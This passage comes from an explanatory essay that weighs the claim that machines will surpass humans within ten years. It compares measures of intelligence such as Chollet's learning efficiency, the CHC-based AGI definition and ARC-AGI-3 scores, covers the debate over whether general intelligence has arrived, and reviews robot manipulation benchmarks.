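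On this definition, a system's intelligence depends on which tasks it has to learn. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. A method can therefore be good at some problems only by being worse at others. He accepts that our universe does not present all possible problems equally, and asks whether human intelligence would extend to all the problems it does present.

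He thinks it would not, and compares it to physical fitness. People who run well would probably also be better than average at swimming and throwing, so a set of athletic tests would produce a general fitness factor, much like the general factor in IQ tests. Yet the fittest athlete could not function on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three, and practically helpless in four. They can find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

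"General" intelligence, then, is always general over some range of tasks, and Chollet considers the value of any range subjective. We might not even recognise intelligence in a system whose range did not overlap with ours, and Dolgikh's drifting machines could eventually become such systems. Chollet argues that human tasks are, for now, the only range that researchers know how to assess meaningfully. He names Legg and Hutter's measure and universal psychometrics as attempts to do without a human frame, and replies that a human frame is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

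Chollet also argues that a fair test should assume only the knowledge people are born with, as described by Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. This knowledge includes a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry, and an understanding that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. The test should not use language, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn what those mean. Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles, to meet these conditions, and people still cite its later versions in disputes about whether AGI has arrived.

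Chollet sees no reason to think that human efficiency is the upper limit. He says a machine could exceed us either by learning human tasks more efficiently or by covering a wider range of tasks.

### Replies to Chollet

Hernández-Orallo had warned three years earlier that people misread the No Free Lunch theorem. The theorem assumes that every problem is as likely as its opposite, but real problems come from physical laws and living creatures, not from random bits. If simple problems are more common than patternless ones, some methods can be better than others overall. Chollet concedes much the same point when he says our universe is a special case, so his argument has to rest on the evidence that human thinking is specialised. But that evidence could equally support Legg and Hutter, since a specialised creature seems a poor standard for intelligence in general.

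Chollet's word "necessary" also covers both the claim that researchers should choose tasks that matter to people and the separate claim that they should score machines against human performance on those tasks. The shapes of proteins matter to people, for example, but nobody can work one out in their head, and researchers check a program's predictions against laboratory measurements rather than human performance. Chollet's argument about scope supports the first claim far better than the second.

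Learning efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure when judging the claim that machines will surpass people within ten years. Practising Dota 2 for 45,000 years is a very inefficient way to learn it, but a developer pays for the practice only once and can then copy the result to any number of machines. A publisher choosing between a translator and a program won't care how many sentences each needed to learn the language. Chollet agrees that performance is a good measure when people want only the task exactly as specified. But most jobs keep changing, and a system that learns slowly will need its developers' help with each change. For whole occupations, both skill and efficiency probably matter.

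His measure also depends on knowing what knowledge people and AI systems start with. Psychologists have not settled what people are born knowing, as Chollet admits. A language model's starting knowledge is also hard to define, because its training on human text could count as built-in knowledge or as an enormous amount of practice. Researchers who classify that training differently could get very different figures for the model's efficiency.

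### The economic case against imitating humans

In 1950 Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a machine tries to give answers that nobody can tell from a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) objects to this human standard, arguing that it has steered researchers towards automation, in which machines take over what workers already do, and away from augmentation, in which machines help workers do things they could not do before.

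When machines can replace workers, the workers lose bargaining power over their pay and eventually in politics, while the machines' owners gain it. The wealth of a fully automated economy could in principle be shared widely, but people whose work nobody needed would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the technology. Brynjolfsson uses the term "Turing Trap" for a situation in which people without power no longer have any way to improve their position.

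Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitating humans creates less value. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had a life of leisure, but still with clay pots and no modern medicine. Most of the value economies have created since then comes from new goods, and he cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

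Automation nevertheless attracts researchers, managers and governments. Researchers find it convenient to copy a human ability because people have already proved that the task is possible. Managers can use a machine for one task without redesigning the business. American tax law also favours machines over workers. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. According to *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023), Brynjolfsson sees the Turing test as an instrument of harm.

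The economic danger he describes comes from machines that replace people, and those machines need not resemble people. A driverless taxi puts a driver out of work even if it detects the road differently from a human. Giving up human-like AI would therefore not be enough to avoid the trap. Some of his evidence is also old. He cites a 2018 study which found that machine learning could not do all the tasks in any of 950 occupations, but AI systems have changed a great deal since then.

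His argument is about which machines to build. If a program keeps accounts better than accountants do, a comparison showing this is accurate even if building the program was unwise. But his argument does give researchers a reason to publish other measurements alongside comparisons with humans, because developers tend to improve whatever the best-known tests reward.

### Measuring people and machines together

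Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose measuring how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it, rather than whether the system alone beats a human baseline, the conventional standard for calling a problem solved. They would keep cheap tests of the system alone for basic screening, use simulated partners while developers are improving it, and save tests with real people for systems close to release.

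They cite some evidence that the best machine is not always the best partner. Research by Gagan Bansal and others shows that a more accurate AI can make a team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when it will be wrong. In another study they describe, non-experts who asked a language model for comments on their own writing came close to expert quality. When experts let the model write the draft, their work got worse because they stuck too closely to it. A 2024 review they cite found that adding an AI to a team often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

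The first experiment they suggest would use real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects. Some would go to programmers working alone, some to an AI alone, and some to programmers working with an AI, either together in real time or by passing work back and forth. The researchers would measure how many issues each group resolved and how quickly, check the quality of the code, and record whether people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without help before and after, to see whether they had learned anything.

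This could serve as a way to tell whether machines have surpassed people, though Kulveit and colleagues don't propose it as one. Suppose programmers alone fix 40 issues out of 100, the AI alone fixes 60, and the two together fix 75. By the usual convention the AI has surpassed the programmers, but they still add 15 fixes. If a later AI fixes 90 with or without the programmers, they no longer add anything to that task. The later result matters much more to anyone interested in jobs, but comparing the AI alone with programmers alone would show the AI ahead in both cases.

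Such tests are slow and expensive, and the results depend heavily on who takes part. People who are good at working with AI will get more out of it, and Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers need a way to measure that skill before they can interpret the other results. Simulated partners would be cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that today's simulations probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety. A badly designed way for people and AI to work together could also wrongly make the people look useless.

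### What each measure could show about surpassing humans

| Measure | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Whether a machine achieves goals better than people across all computable environments | Where people score, and whether the ranking would survive a change of language |
| Scales of task demand | Whether a machine can solve harder problems than people can, one ability at a time | How to combine the abilities, and what to do about those without a scale |
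| Learning efficiency | Whether a machine needs less practice than people to learn new human tasks | Whether it already works better than people after far more practice |
| Human and AI teams | Whether a person still adds anything to the machine's work | How much of the result depends on the people chosen and how they worked with it |

Comparing AI with people on a neutral measure still requires human scores, but the measure's units need not come from people. The Celsius scale takes its fixed points from water, yet a thermometer can show whether a bath is hotter than a person. Similarly, a test like the C-Test can rank people and machines on a scale derived from neither.

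The broadest of these scales has no human scores, and the C-Test, which has some, covers little more than letter sequences. The most useful evidence on whether machines will surpass people in their occupations within ten years would come from comparing people alone, machines alone and both together on work that somebody needs done.

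## The dispute over general intelligence

Many critics of the ten-year claim accept that machines already beat people at many tasks, but object that machines lack people's flexibility in taking on unfamiliar ones. A nurse who moves to a hospital with different equipment, for example, is useful within days. If engineers have to build or retrain a system for every new task, machines are unlikely to outperform people in practically every domain by 2036, because new tasks will keep appearing.

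### The objection from flexibility

Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of machine intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to use one core set of mental resources for a wide range of tasks. By that definition, a person is more intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo plays Go better, but it could not use what it learned from millions of games against itself for other tasks. They concluded that its victories showed only that Go does not require general intelligence.

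Shevlin and colleagues did not hold machines to a specifically human standard. They considered the social learning of bees and the tool use of crows well ahead of any machine of the time, because animals achieve their goals in changing surroundings. In their competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, programs had to solve problems from animal research in a simulated world with realistic physics. The programs could explore a playground beforehand but could not practise the test problems. Shevlin and colleagues also suggested measuring how well a system transfers what it learns to other tasks and how long it retains it. When neural networks learned a second task, they often lost what they had learned from the first.

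They saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have general intelligence, since animals have it. They thought bigger networks and more computing power might be enough if animal minds work largely by association. They expected the following decade to be crucial in settling whether AI needed major new ideas.

Seven years later, the claim that each system does only one thing is out of date, since a single language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. The objection's point about learning has held up better. A chatbot's parameters usually stay the same however many people talk to it, and in April 2026 Hassabis still listed continuous learning among the unsolved problems.

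Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, now puts the objection mainly in terms of learning and planning. He is one of the authors of a paper by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which argues that language models become unreliable over long tasks. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. If every token has a chance $e$ of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

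$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

If a language model averaged one mistake per thousand tokens, a 100-token answer would be right about 90% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer systems that use a simplified internal representation to predict how a situation will develop, instead of predicting every word or pixel. Such a system, called a world model, would let a machine simulate an action before taking it.

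The formula holds only if mistakes are independent and nothing can repair them. A model that checks its work can correct a wrong step. Models that write out long chains of reasoning often do better than those that answer at once, which would not happen if every extra token made failure more likely. The formula is still a fair warning about steps that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment.

Some critics go further, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible. One argument on the other side uses the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as desired. If human intelligence amounts to such a function, then some network could reproduce it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* answers that this establishes nothing. The theorems do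 show only that a suitable network exists, not how large it must be or whether training would find it. But the failure of this argument does not prove that AGI is impossible, and Shevlin and colleagues' argument from animals does not use the theorems.

### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people have general intelligence. They cite Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. He is good compared with other people, but a programmer can now write a much stronger chess program without much difficulty. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is much less bad than the rest. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot perceive what they cannot do.

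Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues that human intelligence is not general. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI, which then fails to multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that most people can't do these things either. Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so a single task that some machine can learn and no human can would show that people aren't general. His candidates include working out a password from the sound of typing and telling from a photograph of the retina whether somebody smokes.

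He also borrows an example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon fitted a baby with a device that shuffled those fibres into a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the same signals, but its wiring depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the picture. LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people. The number of possible orders has more than five million digits, and nearly all of them separate neighbouring fibres. A computer could in principle recover the picture by finding which fibres tend to switch on together.

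Nobody has done that experiment, but the example makes it easy to believe that human learning has narrow limits. Yampolskiy's definition is the weaker part of his argument. Under it, an agent isn't general if any other agent can learn something it can't, so a machine that matched the best human in every field might not qualify. He accepts this and treats AGI as equal in capability to superintelligence. People who forecast AGI usually mean something much less demanding.

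### All possible problems and human problems

"General" can mean able to handle all possible problems, or able to handle the range of problems that people handle. The first is out of reach for any brain or machine, as some counting shows. Take rules that turn a set of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. There are 16 such rules for two inputs, about 4 billion for five and about $10^{308}$ for ten. For $n$ inputs the number is

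$$2^{2^n}$$

A typical rule for 60 inputs would take about 144,000 terabytes to write down, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. A brain or computer can therefore apply only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

The No Free Lunch theorem implies that learning doesn't help with patternless problems. Suppose somebody sees the first two of three coin tosses and has to guess the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every way of guessing is right for four of them. Always guessing that the third toss will match the second works better only if matching tosses are more common, as they would be with a biased coin. Most human problems have patterns, as the biased coin does, so a person or machine could be general across them while being hopeless at nearly all the problems mathematicians can define.

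This distinction came up in December 2025, when Hassabis posted on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Musk posted that Hassabis was right. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk hold that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they are not confusing the two, because people have neither general nor universal intelligence. They argue that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems within those limits.

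Hassabis is right that the two ideas differ, but his condition "given enough time, memory and data" makes generality too easy to achieve. A clerk with unlimited paper and a printed copy of a chess program could work out its moves by hand, perhaps taking a thousand years per move, but nobody would call the clerk a chess champion. Goldfeder and colleagues' reply makes generality too hard to achieve, since every possible machine also handles only a tiny fraction of all problems. Neither argument is very relevant to the ten-year claim, which concerns problems that people can solve or want solved.

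Goldfeder and colleagues classify definitions by whether a system must already be able to do things or only be able to learn them, and by the range of tasks. The same two questions separate the definitions in this dispute:

| Source | What the system must do | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals | All computable environments |
| Yampolskiy | Learn | Anything that any agent can learn |
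| *A Definition of AGI* | Perform | Mental tasks of a well-educated adult |
| OpenAI's charter | Perform | Most economically valuable work |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Human tasks, plus useful ones beyond people |

The last row is their replacement for AGI, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. Like Chollet, they would judge it by how quickly it learns, but they reject his view that human performance should be the benchmark.

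This change is sensible in one respect, because nobody can list every skill to test. But a system that can learn to beat people at any human task is general across human tasks, whatever its designers call it, and considerably more capable than Hassabis's AGI. The definition also contains the words "exceed humans", so researchers could not apply it without comparing systems with humans, which Goldfeder and colleagues want to move away from. They also leave open how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful.

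### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that machines with general intelligence already exist. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to an account by Erika Johnson for the University of California, they think a system can meet this definition without being perfect, covering every subject, working like a human mind or exceeding human ability. They consider it unfair to demand that a machine know everything, since no person does.

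They sort the evidence into three levels, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert performance such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad, and revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They say leading language models have reached the first two. At the first level, other researchers at the same university found in March 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took real people for humans.

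Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that models need far more data than children. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. Another objection is that models don't act on their own initiative. Their reply to this is to compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when someone asked it a question.

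Philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, in which case an oracle might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human tasks but call it anthropocentric to require a body, although many human tasks involve moving one. Kenny Easwaran singled out their assumption that humans have general intelligence. Their conclusion is therefore that language models have general intelligence if individual people do, and LeCun would reject that premise.

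Tim Maudlin's objection is about how a machine produces its answers. In principle, a giant table could list a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table could never exist, since covering all 1,000-character messages in a 30-character alphabet would take about $10^{1477}$ entries, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin knows this, and he is right that good answers do not by definition amount to intelligence. But language models are far too small to be such tables, so they must be using regularities in language and in the world. Maudlin would still deny that this is intelligence unless the process resembled ours closely enough, so his test is for human-like AI rather than human-level AI.

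Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that only people are black boxes. We credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we already know that language models work by predicting tokens. But this implies that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists explained every step by which a brain produces speech. We can also know that a model predicts tokens without knowing much about how it does so, and Bergen says that researchers do not understand why the models they have built are so successful.

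Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the most detailed reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which restates the objection from flexibility. They say that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on tests. Companies often train models on questions much like the test questions. In one study of medical AI, models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed information the models should have needed, and became unstable after minor changes. In another study, people and models often agreed in their final ratings of how reliable news sources were, but when the evidence was thin, people held back while models tended to give confident ratings anyway.

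Those two studies are good evidence that a high score can come from a brittle method. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and a small effect could also mean that firms are slow to reorganise around capable machines. They also dismiss models' proofs of some open mathematical problems as rapid searching and recombining of known techniques, but that description applies at most to the proofs known in early 2026.

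*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also argues that rising benchmark scores cannot show that machines have met the requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of them. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that machines would fail better ones.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating AGI as something a system either has or lacks. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed a framework that instead divides AGI into levels, based on how well a system performs and across how many tasks. There is still disagreement about how the framework rates language models. *What General Intelligence Requires* says it puts them at the "emerging" level of AGI, while Krakauer reads it as rating them competent but narrow.

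*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI) as if the two were the same. The label has also had contractual consequences. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025 gave Microsoft the first right to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, and would need a definition of AGI to do so.

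### A definition built on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most specific candidate. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on which mental tests people tend to do well on together. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such tests for machines, with these scores out of ten for each ability:

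| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
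| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The totals don't show how uneven the scores are. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which includes sticking to a user's correction in later conversations and remembering the gist of a story. The biggest improvement between the models, from zero to seven, was in reasoning about new problems, the ability that machines lack according to the objection from flexibility. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores show how uneven AI abilities were in 2025, not how uneven they are now.

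Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, shares Fourati's objection to the equal weights and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. He says that a very long context window (the text a model can take into account at once) or the use of outside records disguises this problem in many models. Whether these methods only disguise it depends on the job. A doctor also uses an outside record when she reads a patient's notes before each visit, but the notes can't replace what she has learned from years of treating patients.

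The definition excludes physical skills and the specialised knowledge that particular jobs need. Aguilera Briones points out that it also doesn't specify whether a machine that performs only when prompted qualifies. Conner disagrees with Chen and colleagues on this point.

A bigger limitation for the ten-year claim is that no ability can earn more than ten points. A model that became a thousand times better at mathematics than GPT-5 would earn no extra points. A machine that scored 100% would at least match an educated adult in every ability, and by then it might have been far ahead in most of them for years.

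### The ARC tests

Chollet's ARC puzzles test flexibility more directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule changes the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers are of little use.

The original puzzles no longer separate people from machines. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of 52 cents a puzzle. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and in March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like worlds without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all of these worlds. A machine's score depends on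 how many actions it takes compared with people, so a machine that stumbles on the answer after thousands of moves gets little credit.

The best score at the release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. On 3 September the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so it is the one to compare with other models' scores. The higher score used a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing context, which is what the model keeps in view as the record of its moves grows.

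The two scores suggest that much of Astra's difficulty lay in keeping track of its own experience rather than in discovering the rules. That fits the low marks for memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. An employer would count the harness as part of the machine, because she would be buying the whole product. For a researcher who wants to know what the model can do without help designed by its maker, 62.7% is the better figure.

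OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Caution is justified because the test's worlds are small and respond at once, whereas a manager may wait a year to learn whether a decision was right. Developers also had six months to study the format and may have trained their models for it. Even so, the rise in scores from half a percent to more than 60% on the same test in six months is strong evidence against the view that machines can succeed only at what they have already practised. The critics of Chen and colleagues wrote before this rise.

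The low scores at each release also need some caution, because the foundation looks for problems that people find easy and machines find hard. A new version is therefore likely to begin with low scores however capable machines have become overall. This makes ARC good at finding the remaining gaps in what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, but poor at showing how much those gaps matter. Two earlier gaps closed so quickly that a present weakness is also a poor guide to what machines will be unable to do in 2036.

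### Many narrow systems instead of one general system

Korteling and colleagues think the dispute matters less than it seems. They accept that AGI would be more flexible than narrow AI and would need less human help to finish what it leaves undone. But they argue that people underestimate narrow systems by considering them one at a time. As engineers connect more of them, the collection could surpass people in a growing range of areas, even if no single system in it is general.

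Goldfeder and colleagues also favour specialists. They reason that a system with limited energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks. Training a model on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the same parameters. AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein shapes because its designers worked on nothing else, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry could match it.

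This argument is strongest for tasks that have little in common, such as predicting protein structures and folding laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Law, medicine and accounting all require careful reading and reasoning, so training on one may improve performance on the others. Krakauer's finding that language models' scores mostly rise together suggests that this often happens. Goldfeder and colleagues also point to models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, but those subsets belong to a single model that can still take on a wide range of tasks.

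Connecting separate systems creates its own difficulties. Fifty systems have 1,225 possible pairs, and engineers would have to make sure that every pair that exchanges information uses it in the same way. Mistakes also add up along a chain of programs, following the same formula LeCun uses for tokens. If ten programs each work correctly 95% of the time and none can catch another's mistakes, the chain works about 60% of the time.

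A case that no specialist program covers is a harder problem. Suppose an insurer has separate programs for reading claim forms, estimating repair costs from photographs, detecting fraud and writing letters. Then a customer claims for a car that a delivery drone has fallen on, and the drone's owner disputes who was flying it. Each program can process its part, but something has to recognise that the usual procedure doesn't fit and choose what to do instead. If engineers build a coordinating program that can do this for any unusual claim, that program has the flexibility they hoped to do without.

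Korteling and colleagues largely concede this. They say that narrow AI is unsuitable for situations with little structure, such as emergencies, and describe people as the "crucial connecting and supervising factor". They therefore argue that narrow systems and people together can achieve a great deal without AGI. This is plausible, but it gives little support to the ten-year claim, because people would still be doing the work that requires general intelligence.

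Their one example of a newer approach also suggests a move away from narrow systems. They mention that GPT-3 could learn various language tasks from a handful of examples, and they expect similar systems for images and sound. Language models have since become broader, and developers often give them narrow tools, as Webb and colleagues did when they let GPT-4 write and run programs to look up letters. The model then chooses the tool and interprets the result, which is the connecting role that Korteling and colleagues reserved for people. Narrow systems could therefore contribute much of the ability needed to surpass humans, if the general model connecting them handled unforeseen cases at least as well as the people it replaced.

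## Robots and automated vehicles

A language model might settle the insurance dispute over the fallen drone, but a person or a robot would still have to lift the drone off the car. The ten-year claim usually covers robots as well as software, and machines have so far made much less progress in handling objects and walking than in using language. Driving is the main exception. Companies already run driverless taxis on public roads, so driving is also a good case for testing how much the choice of standard matters.

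### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, which Korteling and colleagues used to show that tasks people find hard need not be complex, applies to movement as well as recognition. Computers do long division instantly, but robots struggle to cross a cluttered room. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained the paradox by evolution in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), much as Korteling and colleagues later did. Brains had hundreds of millions of years to get good at recognition and navigation, but survival never depended on long division.

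Moravec thought faster computers would close the gap, and he estimated how fast they would need to be. Circuits in the retina check about a million tiny regions of the image for edges and movement, ten times a second each. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those circuits, so he estimated that matching it would take roughly 100 trillion. A home computer of 2008 managed about 10 billion, enough in his view to match the brain of a guppy. He expected robots with lizard-like minds to be dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010, and robots with human intellect by 2040.

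The 2010 forecast failed. Moravec had also said that it would count against his reasoning if robots still lacked some skills once their computers were powerful enough to match a whole brain. High-end graphics chips now perform more than 100 trillion simple operations a second, and robots still can't do most housework. This suggests that robots lack something besides computing power, but it isn't conclusive, because his estimate of the brain's power was rough and an operation on a graphics chip isn't quite the same as one of his instructions.

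The evolutionary explanation also has problems. It predicts that the oldest abilities are the hardest to reproduce, but computers became good at labelling photographs several years before they could hold a conversation, even though animals could see long before anyone spoke. The supply of data explains this order at least as well. The internet holds billions of pictures and a vast amount of text, but hardly any data on what a hand feels as it fastens a button.

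The paradox may also come partly from selective attention. People remember the cases that fit, such as chess and walking, and overlook tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting red balls from blue ones, or hard for both, such as predicting an earthquake. A fair test would need a neutral list of tasks, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt anyone can draw up. The paradox describes many robots' present weaknesses well, but nobody can use it to predict how long those weaknesses will last.

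### Tests in unfamiliar places

The impressive videos that robot companies publish show only the attempts they chose to share. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better test. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, full-time operators hired for the study tried out eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Five of the systems were vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The other three were general AI agents.

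In each of 5,699 comparisons, two systems attempted the same task with the same robot, objects and starting positions, without practice. The operators did not know which system was which. The general agents did about as well as the specialised robot models, but none of the eight systems could complete tasks reliably.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the specialised models learned. They gave each model 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, which included folding towels, opening a microwave door and standing a fallen bottle upright. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the robots, and then the models tried the same tasks with the same robots in the same places. On the only humanoid, a Unitree G1, no model completed any of the robot's five tasks. On average, the models got between 13% and 23% of the way through these tasks.

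People recorded those demonstrations by steering the same humanoid through the same tasks with a virtual-reality headset, so its body was presumably capable of them and the software was the weaker part. But the result covers only one type of humanoid with simple grippers, and 100 demonstrations is few. Another humanoid with more training might do better.

The models' rankings also varied a great deal between robots. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the models rank in the same order on every robot. Rankings before practice also did not predict rankings after it well. It is therefore hard to give one figure for how good robots are, for much the same reason that it is hard to put intelligence on one scale.

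In smaller studies, robots' success depends heavily on the task. *π0.5*, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, came first on two of the robots in the *RoboColosseum* practice tests. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), it put a named object in a named place in 19 of 20 trials, but failed all 20 when it had to work out which object the instruction meant, such as glue for fixing a mug. The paper's own system, which adds a layer to coordinate the robot's actions, succeeded every time. That perfect score needs some caution because the system's developers ran the test, with only five trials per task, but the contrast in *π0.5*'s results is too large to be chance.

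In simulation, a robot model's scores depend heavily on the benchmark. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) reports a model that succeeded 97.9% of the time on the LIBERO benchmark and 50.0% of the time on RoboCasa. On physical robots, small changes to the setup also matter. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), moving the camera or changing where the objects start usually reduces a general-purpose model's performance more than changing the lighting or background does. ACT, an older method that *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) uses as a baseline, succeeded in 18% of trials under the conditions it had trained for and 8% under unfamiliar ones.

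### Speed and paid work

Robots are slow even when they succeed. In *RePace* (2026), a robot arm took an average of 41.6 seconds to stack a cup and succeeded in 72% of trials. The researchers' method for speeding up the demonstrations cut the average time to 21.4 seconds, with one fewer success in 32 trials. Both averages exclude failures. If a failure takes as long as a success, the faster robot needs about 31 seconds per stacked cup. The study didn't time people, but most adults would probably need two or three seconds.

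Calling a more capable model for help slows a robot down. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a system in which π0.5 controls the robot and calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when something goes wrong. Without these calls, π0.5 took about seven or eight steps a second on two of the test suites. With calls and recovery included, the overall rate fell to 2.58 steps a second.

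There is little direct evidence about humanoid robots in paid work. Some second-hand evidence comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded companies that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which executives at humanoid companies tried to lower expectations. The chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said his company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. These remarks date from December 2025, and factories may have found more uses for humanoids since then. The remarks are still more credible than a sales pitch, because the executives had strong reason to sound optimistic.

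Brooks points out that his former company sold thousands of humanoids to factories between 2012 and 2018. They had arms and a torso but no legs, and one ran for more than 35,000 hours, equivalent to four years of nonstop use. So humanoids have already done commercial work, if the term includes robots without legs. Musk's forecast of a billion humanoids by 2036 requires a very different machine, one that can start a job without anyone rearranging the workplace for it.

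### Brooks on touch and walking

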